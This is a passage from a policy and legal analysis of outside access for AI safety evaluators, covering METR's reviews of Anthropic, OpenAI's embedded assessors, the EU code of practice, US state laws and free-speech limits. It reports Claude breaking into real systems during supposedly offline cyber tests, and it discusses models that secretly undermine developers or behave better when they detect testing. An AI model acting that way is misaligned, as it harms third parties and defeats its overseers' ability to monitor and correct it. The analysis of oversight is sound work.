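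Anthropic gave METR far more material for its next review, in November, including the private Risk Report and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this review. This power was broader than the one it had announced in October, perhaps because the two sides had agreed on the terms before then. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

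*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that only an evaluator given access could see. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

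### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12, in response to Anthropic's pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that assessors should give OpenAI time to fix any problems they found before publishing them. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less obviously for evidence that training has made a model deceptive, since attackers gain little from knowing that and the public may want to know quickly.

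OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four assessors on November 16. The table relies mostly on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints, data, monitoring records and contact with researchers |
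| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work with OpenAI's researchers on the models' internals |

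Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each of them and may screen for problems such as security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any requests they make for more access during the pilot. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

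Transluce controls its own report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the released models behaved honestly in Transluce's tests but an internal one lied, Transluce could publish only the results for the released models, although it could tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions.

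The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. The committee is better placed than a project manager to act on bad news, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information that employees give it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This would probably keep such employees from reporting anything embarrassing.

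Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for two outside evaluators until OpenAI fired him and two other safety staff, called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise". Korbak has reason to be angry with the company, but Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

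OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It gave access voluntarily, and starting with small pilots is a reasonable way to learn how to protect sensitive material. But Altman could have promised only a small pilot from the start.

### Apollo's complaint

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They would investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. Apollo also got the right, which it considered essential, to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

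It used that right within three weeks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes a social media post in which Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

OpenAI's November announcement had mentioned selected models and checkpoints, along with records of internal behavior. If Meinke is right, Apollo could perhaps answer part of its first question, about training, for only one model, but it could say little about how OpenAI's models behave when the company's own staff use them. Nightingale judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

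Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". By "initial", Chen may have meant that OpenAI planned to start with one model and add others later. But he did not say what the initial access was, at least in the remarks Faisal quotes. Talks were still going on in early December, so OpenAI may yet give Apollo more access.

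EconoTimes reports that Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, presumably because some access was better than none and might lead to more.

Chen also said that OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during the talks. Apollo had permission to describe the limits on its access, but doing so annoyed the company that would decide whether to relax them. A law against closing accounts would not have helped Apollo, because OpenAI did not close any. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" material and kept the right to choose what that included.

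### The UK's AI Security Institute

Government testers who depend on voluntary cooperation can be in the same position. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked that the UK's AI Security Institute not receive these models until after American testing, according to the *Politico* report cited by Kelly.

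A senior US official told *Politico* the reason was that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That explains why the US wanted to go first, but not why the British had to wait until after the launch. By then almost anyone could use the public versions, so withholding those from the institute would have protected very little. Testers often want a version with fewer safeguards, which would have been more sensitive.

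According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Neither company answered his questions before he published. The institute could still buy access to the released models like any other customer, but that would not replace testing before launch, when a developer can more easily delay the release.

The British institute's testing had recently been useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions an incident that the institute had reported while testing Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to study the transcripts. Leaving aside rules that compel companies to cooperate with regulators, the institute had no obvious way to insist on cooperation under a voluntary arrangement.

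### How the arrangements compare

The next table sets the best-documented private arrangements beside Marija's ordinary account.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Marija |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Not announced | One |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks | Until she finishes or the company bans her |
| Depth | Similar to the company's risk assessors | Selected material, now in dispute | A few models and selected tests | The public product |
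| Who sets the questions | Mostly METR | Agreed in advance | Agreed in advance | Marija |
| What the company can remove from the report | Certain kinds of sensitive information | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by staff | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Nothing |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of the three embedded ones on paper, and it comes closest to the recommendations in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. That September paper calls for continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Six weeks at OpenAI is far short of continuous assessment, though Transluce does have the clear route for escalating disputes that the paper also recommends.

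Marija has the shallowest access but the most freedom to publish. METR and Apollo together have announced places for twelve people, whereas more than 350 researchers and advocates signed the 2024 letter asking for safe harbors. Most people who want to test these models will therefore never get a place inside the company.

### The case for a few insiders

Some dangers arise inside the developer's company, where customers cannot see them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may do harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo argues that testing the final version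 could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

An evaluator can help a developer find incidents almost by accident, as happened at Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Outsiders could not have found the fourth case by prompting the public chatbot.

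Security is another argument for keeping the group small, because each organization that holds a developer's secrets is another place they could be stolen from. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a university department with less money and fewer specialists might have fared worse. Embedded evaluators reduce this risk by working on the company's own equipment.

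Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out at a conference in October that reviewers also need skills suited to the system they are reviewing, EconoTimes reports. Ten good evaluators with access to internal records would probably learn more about whether a model was secretly sabotaging its successor than 10,000 customers could.

### How permission can shape findings

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic could ask METR to leave at any time.

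Six people working 2,000 hours a year each would need almost 670 years to spend one minute on each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. Even the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first search flagged would take them nearly 13 years. A team that size has to work from samples or let an AI model do most of the reading, as Anthropic did with Claude.

METR's reviews are fairly good evidence against the charge that it is too friendly with the developers it reviews to criticize them. An organization that wanted to please Anthropic would not have called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", especially when Anthropic could veto the review. But a veto also makes such evidence hard to interpret, because the public sees only the reviews that the developer did not block. Anthropic's promise in October to give up its veto over METR's reviews was therefore a real improvement.

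A developer that controls access can influence an evaluation without censoring it. It can choose an organization whose methods it likes, or steer the work toward a question it expects to have a favorable answer. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its conclusions. For example, Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI decides how much to show it next. Nothing suggests that Transluce will go easy on OpenAI, but readers have to trust that it won't.

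Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a private review would depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment even if they were completely independent. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Other experts cannot properly dispute the reviewers' judgment without seeing the evidence. This is a good argument for publishing more, though some evidence would help attackers.

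Independent testers can supply evidence, and the developer has no right to edit it. For example, an embedded team might report that a chatbot's safeguards work in English. If an independent tester then finds that they fail 5% of the time in Maltese, the embedded team can use its access to find out why.

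## Access that laws and codes already require

METR and Apollo have access at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies granted it. Some laws and codes now require developers to give outsiders access, but nearly all of them let the developer or a regulator choose who gets it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to what Marija needs, because companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators. But the code is voluntary, and it probably protects only evaluators the company has accepted.

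### Outside testing under the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. The Act leaves most of the details open, so a group of independent experts wrote a code that companies can follow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most capable models, and its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need it.

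A company that signs this chapter has to bring in outsiders at two stages. Before release, independent external evaluators have to test the model for systemic risks. Testing is compulsory for four of these risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need.

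The company can skip this stage if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without outsiders if it looked for qualified ones early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough.

After release, the company has to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

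- the most capable version on the market
- the model's chain of thought, if there is one
- the version with the fewest safeguards

Free access would be worth a lot to Marija, because looking for rare failures in Maltese could cost her $630,000 at the ordinary price.

Marija could qualify as an evaluator without an institution behind her, because the code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organization that does not depend on the company and reaches its own conclusions. The company has to publish its criteria for assessing applications, so it cannot simply pick evaluators it is friendly with. But the code does not define an "adequate number" of evaluators, so a company could accept two large organizations and turn Marija down.

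Her subject might also be a problem, because a recipe for poisoning one person is probably not a systemic risk, which has to affect the European market on a large scale. She would do better to propose studying whether the safeguards against chemical weapons fail in Maltese. Access to a cheap, weak chatbot would be even harder to get, because the company does not have to give free access to a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

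### The ban on retaliation

Companies that sign the chapter promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators because of their testing or what they publish. This combines the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies as long as the evaluators:

1. do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission
2. do not deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, and collect only what is necessary if they do access any
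3. do not deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
4. do not use their findings to threaten anyone
5. follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws

These conditions are easier to meet than the US Justice Department's. Most of them depend on what the evaluator intended, so she does not lose the protection because of an accident, and none requires pure motives. The second condition is also more practical than its equivalent in the 2024 proposal, because someone studying how often a chatbot leaks phone numbers could probably continue after the first leak if she kept only the data the study needed.

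The fifth condition limits the company too, which cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is "exceptionally necessary". That is shorter than the 90 days security researchers usually allow. But a company that disliked a paper could claim that publishing it would increase the risk, and the code does not specify who would settle the dispute before the paper was out of date.

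It also does not define technical retaliation. Closing Marija's account the day after her paper appeared would surely count. But if an automatic filter suspended her account after 111 flagged questions, the company could reply that the filter applies to everyone and the suspension was not retaliation. The promise of access would then help her more than the ban on retaliation, because an evaluator with a suspended account does not have adequate access.

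The company also may not train its models on evaluators' questions or the answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to teach a model to pass a particular test. It may still look at the results to reduce systemic risk. Before release, the company needs the evaluators' permission even to store or analyze their test runs.

The biggest gap concerns people who never applied. The ban on retaliation protects "the independent external evaluators", and it comes just after the passage on selecting them, so the phrase most naturally means evaluators the company has accepted. If Marija bought her own account, she could reasonably argue that she fits the definition anyway, because it does not mention the company's approval and the code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But she would be unwise to risk her account on this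 argument.

### Who signed and what it means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that matters for testers. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek is not on the list.

OpenAI signed the code but still forbids "unsolicited safety testing" in its usage policies. That is consistent with the code if it protects only evaluators OpenAI has accepted, which is presumably how OpenAI reads it.

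Signing the code gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), regulators will focus on whether a signatory follows the code. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for example by comparing them with the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

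A signatory can also withdraw at any time. The AI Act does not forbid retaliation against researchers, so a company that withdrew could ban its evaluators and try to show that it was managing its risks in another way. Withdrawing would bring more attention from regulators, which the company might well want to avoid, but the code gives Marija no procedure for getting her account back.

### What the EU can demand

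The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has much stronger rights than any researcher. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require a company to fix problems. In serious cases, it can ask the company to withdraw a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that refusing access can itself lead to a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

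Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance if the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The office must first consult a board of EU member states, and it may start with a "structured dialogue" about the company's tests and safeguards. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

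Marija could conceivably become one of those experts, but she would then be answering the Commission's questions instead of her own. If she can keep her account long enough to get her Maltese results, she might have more influence by sending them to the panel. A warning based on them could lead to an official evaluation with much deeper access.

The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said they covered "external evaluation", among other subjects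 (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The AI Office may therefore be checking whether the companies have given outside evaluators access.

The AI Office has few people to enforce access. Its evaluation unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request, based on the staff size given in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the office's safety unit. The AI Office also prefers to begin with informal discussions, so it will probably compel access only rarely.

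Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Companies will have retired some of those models by then without having had to give an evaluator access to them.

The AI Act may not cover models that have not been released. Its definition, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes in full, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The code is broader, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's development. But if the Act does not cover unreleased models, a company could refuse to give the AI Office access to them, and customers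 cannot test them either.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that access is necessary but not enough, because companies still decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices so that regulators can compare them. It would also help outside researchers, who would know to test other languages if a company had to say that it tested its safeguards only in English.

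### Researchers and social media data

The EU has more experience of requiring companies to deal with researchers they did not choose. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The first is for data that the public cannot see, such as data on how a platform's recommendations work. A researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do to reduce them. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, decides whether she qualifies and, if she does, orders the platform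 to give her the data. Detailed rules for this took effect in October 2025.

The platform can object to the request for data within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative. If the regulator later decides that the researcher has broken the conditions, it must let her respond before ending her access.

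This procedure would be a good model for deeper access to AI. A regulator could approve Marija's study and order Anthropic to give her a version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic could not use her last paper as a reason to refuse. But a hobbyist would not qualify, and the procedure is too slow and complicated for someone who only wants to keep an ordinary account.

The second route is for data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers still have to be independent, careful with the data and open about their funding, but they do not have to belong to a university or get a regulator's approval. People at nonprofits can use it. This route is closer to the right that self-appointed AI testers want.

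The Commission has enforced that right against X. It opened a case in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered misleading blue checkmarks and a poor archive of advertisements, so the total does not show how much X was fined for obstructing researchers alone. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

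The case against X is a useful precedent because the Commission did not accept the company's terms of service as a reason to keep researchers out. An AI law could treat a ban on "unsolicited safety testing" the same way. But the case took two years, which is longer than many models stay on sale, so Marija would need a much faster remedy.

Article 40 itself does little for people who test AI models. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers some questions in public posts on X, and researchers could probably collect those as public data. But Grok, like most chatbots, generates its private answers only when somebody asks a question, and a right to read what a platform already shows the public does not include a right to put 10,000 questions to a model.

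### American state laws

US state laws mostly require frontier developers to write and follow safety plans. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to METR, the law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they deal with catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model.

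The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the model, but a company that invited none could apparently comply by saying so. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it has no similar protection for customers who find them. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, though this would be less useful to someone who had lost an account than to someone who had witnessed a disaster.

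SB 53 could still help testers indirectly. A developer that breaks a commitment in its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic's framework included a safe harbor, promising not to ban good-faith researchers who study catastrophic risks, California might be able to enforce it. But no company has to include one.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a more detailed framework and gives companies 72 hours to report most critical incidents, compared with California's 15 days. It exempts accredited universities doing academic AI research from developers' duties. This exemption helps universities that train their own large models but doesn't help a toxicologist who wants to test another developer's model.

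Illinois goes furthest in requiring developers to open their records. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting January 1, 2028. The auditor must know about frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the company, and its pay may not depend on what it finds. The developer has to provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit but can require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and keep it secret.

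The audit checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan never mentioned Maltese. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Illinois can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones.

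### Why safety laws may tighten filters

Laws that make developers responsible for catastrophic risks could leave some researchers worse off. In August 2026, disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* reviewed ten measures, four of them already law, from seven states. It found that none contained a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

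This finding concerns people who use AI to test other systems, such as a consultant who asks Claude to look for security holes in a bank's website with the bank's permission. It does not settle the position of people who test Claude itself. According to the article, the bills' exemptions for "evaluating" a model cover only the developer's own testing, and their references to good faith do not cover independent testers. None of the bills makes researchers liable for anything.

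According to the article, when a law lists cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks, the developer has to include them in its safety framework and describe what it will do about them. The developer often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, so it uses a filter that stops both. Once a state can penalize the developer for ignoring its framework, the article argues, the developer has a reason not to loosen the filter.

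The laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut concern disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No ordinary security test does nearly that much harm. But a developer has to act before such harm occurs, so it restricts abilities that might contribute to it.

The company's incentives make this plausible. Marija pays about four cents for each question. Suppose that answering a borderline question carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is then $1, about 24 times what she pays. Refusing her costs the company the four cents but carries no penalty under these laws. The probability is invented, and the real one may be far lower, but a company's lawyers could reasonably tell it to refuse.

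There is still no direct evidence that state laws have tightened any filter, and disclose.io presents that claim as an inference. The companies adopted the filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators without any state law requiring them to.

Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack partly solves the problem because it covers only unauthorized access, which excludes the consultant testing the bank. In the other three states, the definition covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test in which a person directs each step, but it could include an AI agent that scans a bank's systems overnight with nobody watching, even if the bank agreed to the scan.

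Connecticut's definition is still weaker than a safe harbor. The state does not require the developer to treat the consultant's work as a catastrophic risk, but the developer may still refuse or ban her. Another change disclose.io proposes would add a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict authorized security research. This would remove an excuse for blocking researchers, but it would not give them a right to continue either.

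### Verifiers and bills in Congress

Several pending bills would give outsiders more access, but only as official verifiers. New York's S 10373 would require large developers to hire third parties who could see unredacted material, and from 2029 the state would have to accredit those third parties. A companion bill, S 10456, would let a regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks after consulting researchers. Both were in a Senate committee in August 2026, and the legislative session closes at the end of the year.

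The Massachusetts Senate has approved a bill that would require an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The Senate and the state's House were still negotiating over the bill in late August. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, could prevent states from going further. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. A state law against banning researchers could easily impose such an obligation. The bill contains nothing on security research, so it might block state protection without providing any. No committee had scheduled a hearing by August 24, and if Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters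 will have to reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act would create a federal version of the verifier system. The government would license independent organizations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. In July 2026 the act was still a discussion draft by two legislators, one from each party.

Accreditation makes sense for people who will read a company's secrets. But the developer would usually choose and pay the verifier, as companies do with financial auditors. If legislators come to see verifiers as the only legitimate testers, developers will also find it easier to justify banning everyone else.

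### Compelled access in Britain

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data policy, called for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. It argued that the AI Security Institute had world-class technical skills but depended on companies' goodwill and had no link to a body that could act on its findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

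The White House's request in September that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold new models from the institute supported this argument. Under the proposed law, a regulator could have barred the companies from selling those models in Britain until it had tested them. The companies might have delayed the British launch instead, which would have annoyed customers there but protected them from an untested model.

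The state would hold this power. A regulator could use it to follow up Marija's findings, but it would not stop a company from closing her account before she found anything.

### Whom the rules protect

The table separates rules that help a self-appointed researcher from those that help only people whom somebody has approved.

| Rule | Who gets access, and to what | Who approves them | Retaliation it bars | Who enforces it | Protects a self-appointed researcher? |
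|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Independent evaluators: the model, its reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards | The developer, using published criteria | Legal and technical | AI Office, for companies that sign | Probably not until the developer accepts her |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office and its experts: the model | The Commission | None | The Commission, with fines | No |
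| Digital Services Act, non-public data | Researchers at research organizations: platform data | A national regulator | No explicit ban, but the platform cannot choose who qualifies | National regulators and the Commission | No |
| Digital Services Act, public data | Independent researchers, including at nonprofits: public posts and similar data | No regulator | No explicit ban, but terms of service cannot forbid eligible research | The Commission, mainly | Yes, but not for testing AI models |
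| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors: records needed to check compliance | The developer hires them | None against outside testers | The state | No |
| California SB 53 | No outside tester | – | Against employees who report dangers | The state | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside tester | – | None against outside testers | The state | No |
| Connecticut's definition of cyberattack | Nobody | – | None | – | No, though it gives developers less reason to block authorized security work |
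| Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal | A UK regulator: models for testing | Parliament would have to create it | None announced for researchers | The regulator | No |

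## Constitutional and property limits on forcing a company to serve

No rule now in force clearly lets Marija keep testing Claude from an account she bought herself. If an American legislature passed such a rule, a developer would probably challenge it in court. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that the company sued Colorado over the state's AI Act in April 2026.

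A developer would mainly object that a duty to serve interferes with free speech and takes private property. Both objections are serious when a law makes a company change its model's answers or open its files, but much weaker when the law only bars it from interfering with a paying customer's use of the model.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people or companies express things they don't want to. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but it restated the rule that forcing a company to give someone access raises a free-speech problem only if the company is expressing something itself and the access "would alter or disrupt"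 that expression.

The Supreme Court has ruled that a newspaper could refuse to print a politician's reply to its criticism, and that the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade could leave out a gay and lesbian group, because including them would have changed what the newspaper or the parade expressed. But in *PruneYard* (1980) a shopping mall had to let in people handing out leaflets, and in 2006 law schools lost their case against hosting military recruiters, because the mall and the schools weren't expressing anything by letting these people in.

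Legal scholars disagree about whether AI companies express anything through their models' answers. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that they do, because they choose the training data, set the model's goals and shape its guardrails, much as an editor chooses articles. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* summarizes legal scholar Peter Salib's opposing view that nobody communicates anything when ChatGPT writes an answer. Salib reasons that its makers know nothing about most of the subjects it covers, and its users are asking for something new.

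Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The mother of a teenage boy who killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot sued the company, which argued that the output was protected. A federal court in Orlando was "not prepared" to agree at that early stage. Lyons (2026), who thinks many outputs are protected, reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case then settled.

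Refusals may have a stronger claim to protection than answers. In a passage from *Moody* quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people decide what to remove and build an algorithm to remove it, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an AI tool that decides for itself what counts as "hateful". By this reasoning, Claude's refusal to explain poisoning is fairly clearly Anthropic's choice, since its staff decided on it, but nobody at Anthropic chose what Claude writes about soup. Goad (2025), in *Control as a Constitutional Threshold*, suggests that courts borrow copyright law's existing test of how much a human controlled the result.

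### Refusing an answer and refusing a customer

Even if courts accepted all of Barthold's arguments, letting Marija have an account would not change Claude's guardrails. She wants to record what Claude tells everyone else, including its refusals, much as a spectator might count the floats in a parade without asking to join it.

A developer could reply that Claude writes a new answer to each request, so a duty to serve Marija would force the developer to create speech for her. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. But the designer had said she would gladly do other work for gay customers and objected only to the message. The precedent would therefore help a developer defend refusing to give Marija a recipe, but not refusing her an account.

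The law is less settled on whether a company can be forbidden to close an account to punish its owner. Texas also barred social media companies from acting against users because of their views, even views they had expressed elsewhere. This provision is the part of *Moody* most like a ban on closing Marija's account over her last paper, and the Court expressly left it aside. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the majority also did not decide whether companies have a free-speech right to remove users altogether. But the Court noted that a company can be expressing itself in one part of its business and not in another. That favors Marija, because opening and closing accounts looks more like the law schools' recruiting than their teaching.

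The legislature's reasons would also matter. Texas wanted to correct the mix of political views on social media, and the Court held that this was not a valid aim. Finding dangerous flaws would be a much better aim, but legislators would weaken their case by repeatedly complaining that chatbots were too left-wing.

A law that made Anthropic give testers a version of Claude without safeguards would be harder to defend. Claude would then give answers that Anthropic had decided it should not give, which would put Anthropic closer to the newspaper's position. The state could reply that only a few vetted testers would see the answers and that nobody would mistake them for Anthropic's views. No court has had to decide whether that is enough.

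### The dispute over broadband companies

Judges have disagreed about whether companies that carry other people's words have speech rights of their own. A federal appeals court upheld the 2015 net neutrality rules against a free-speech challenge. When the full court declined to rehear the case in 2017, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He thought broadband companies had the same right as cable companies to choose what they carried, and that the government could override that right only by showing that the companies had market power.

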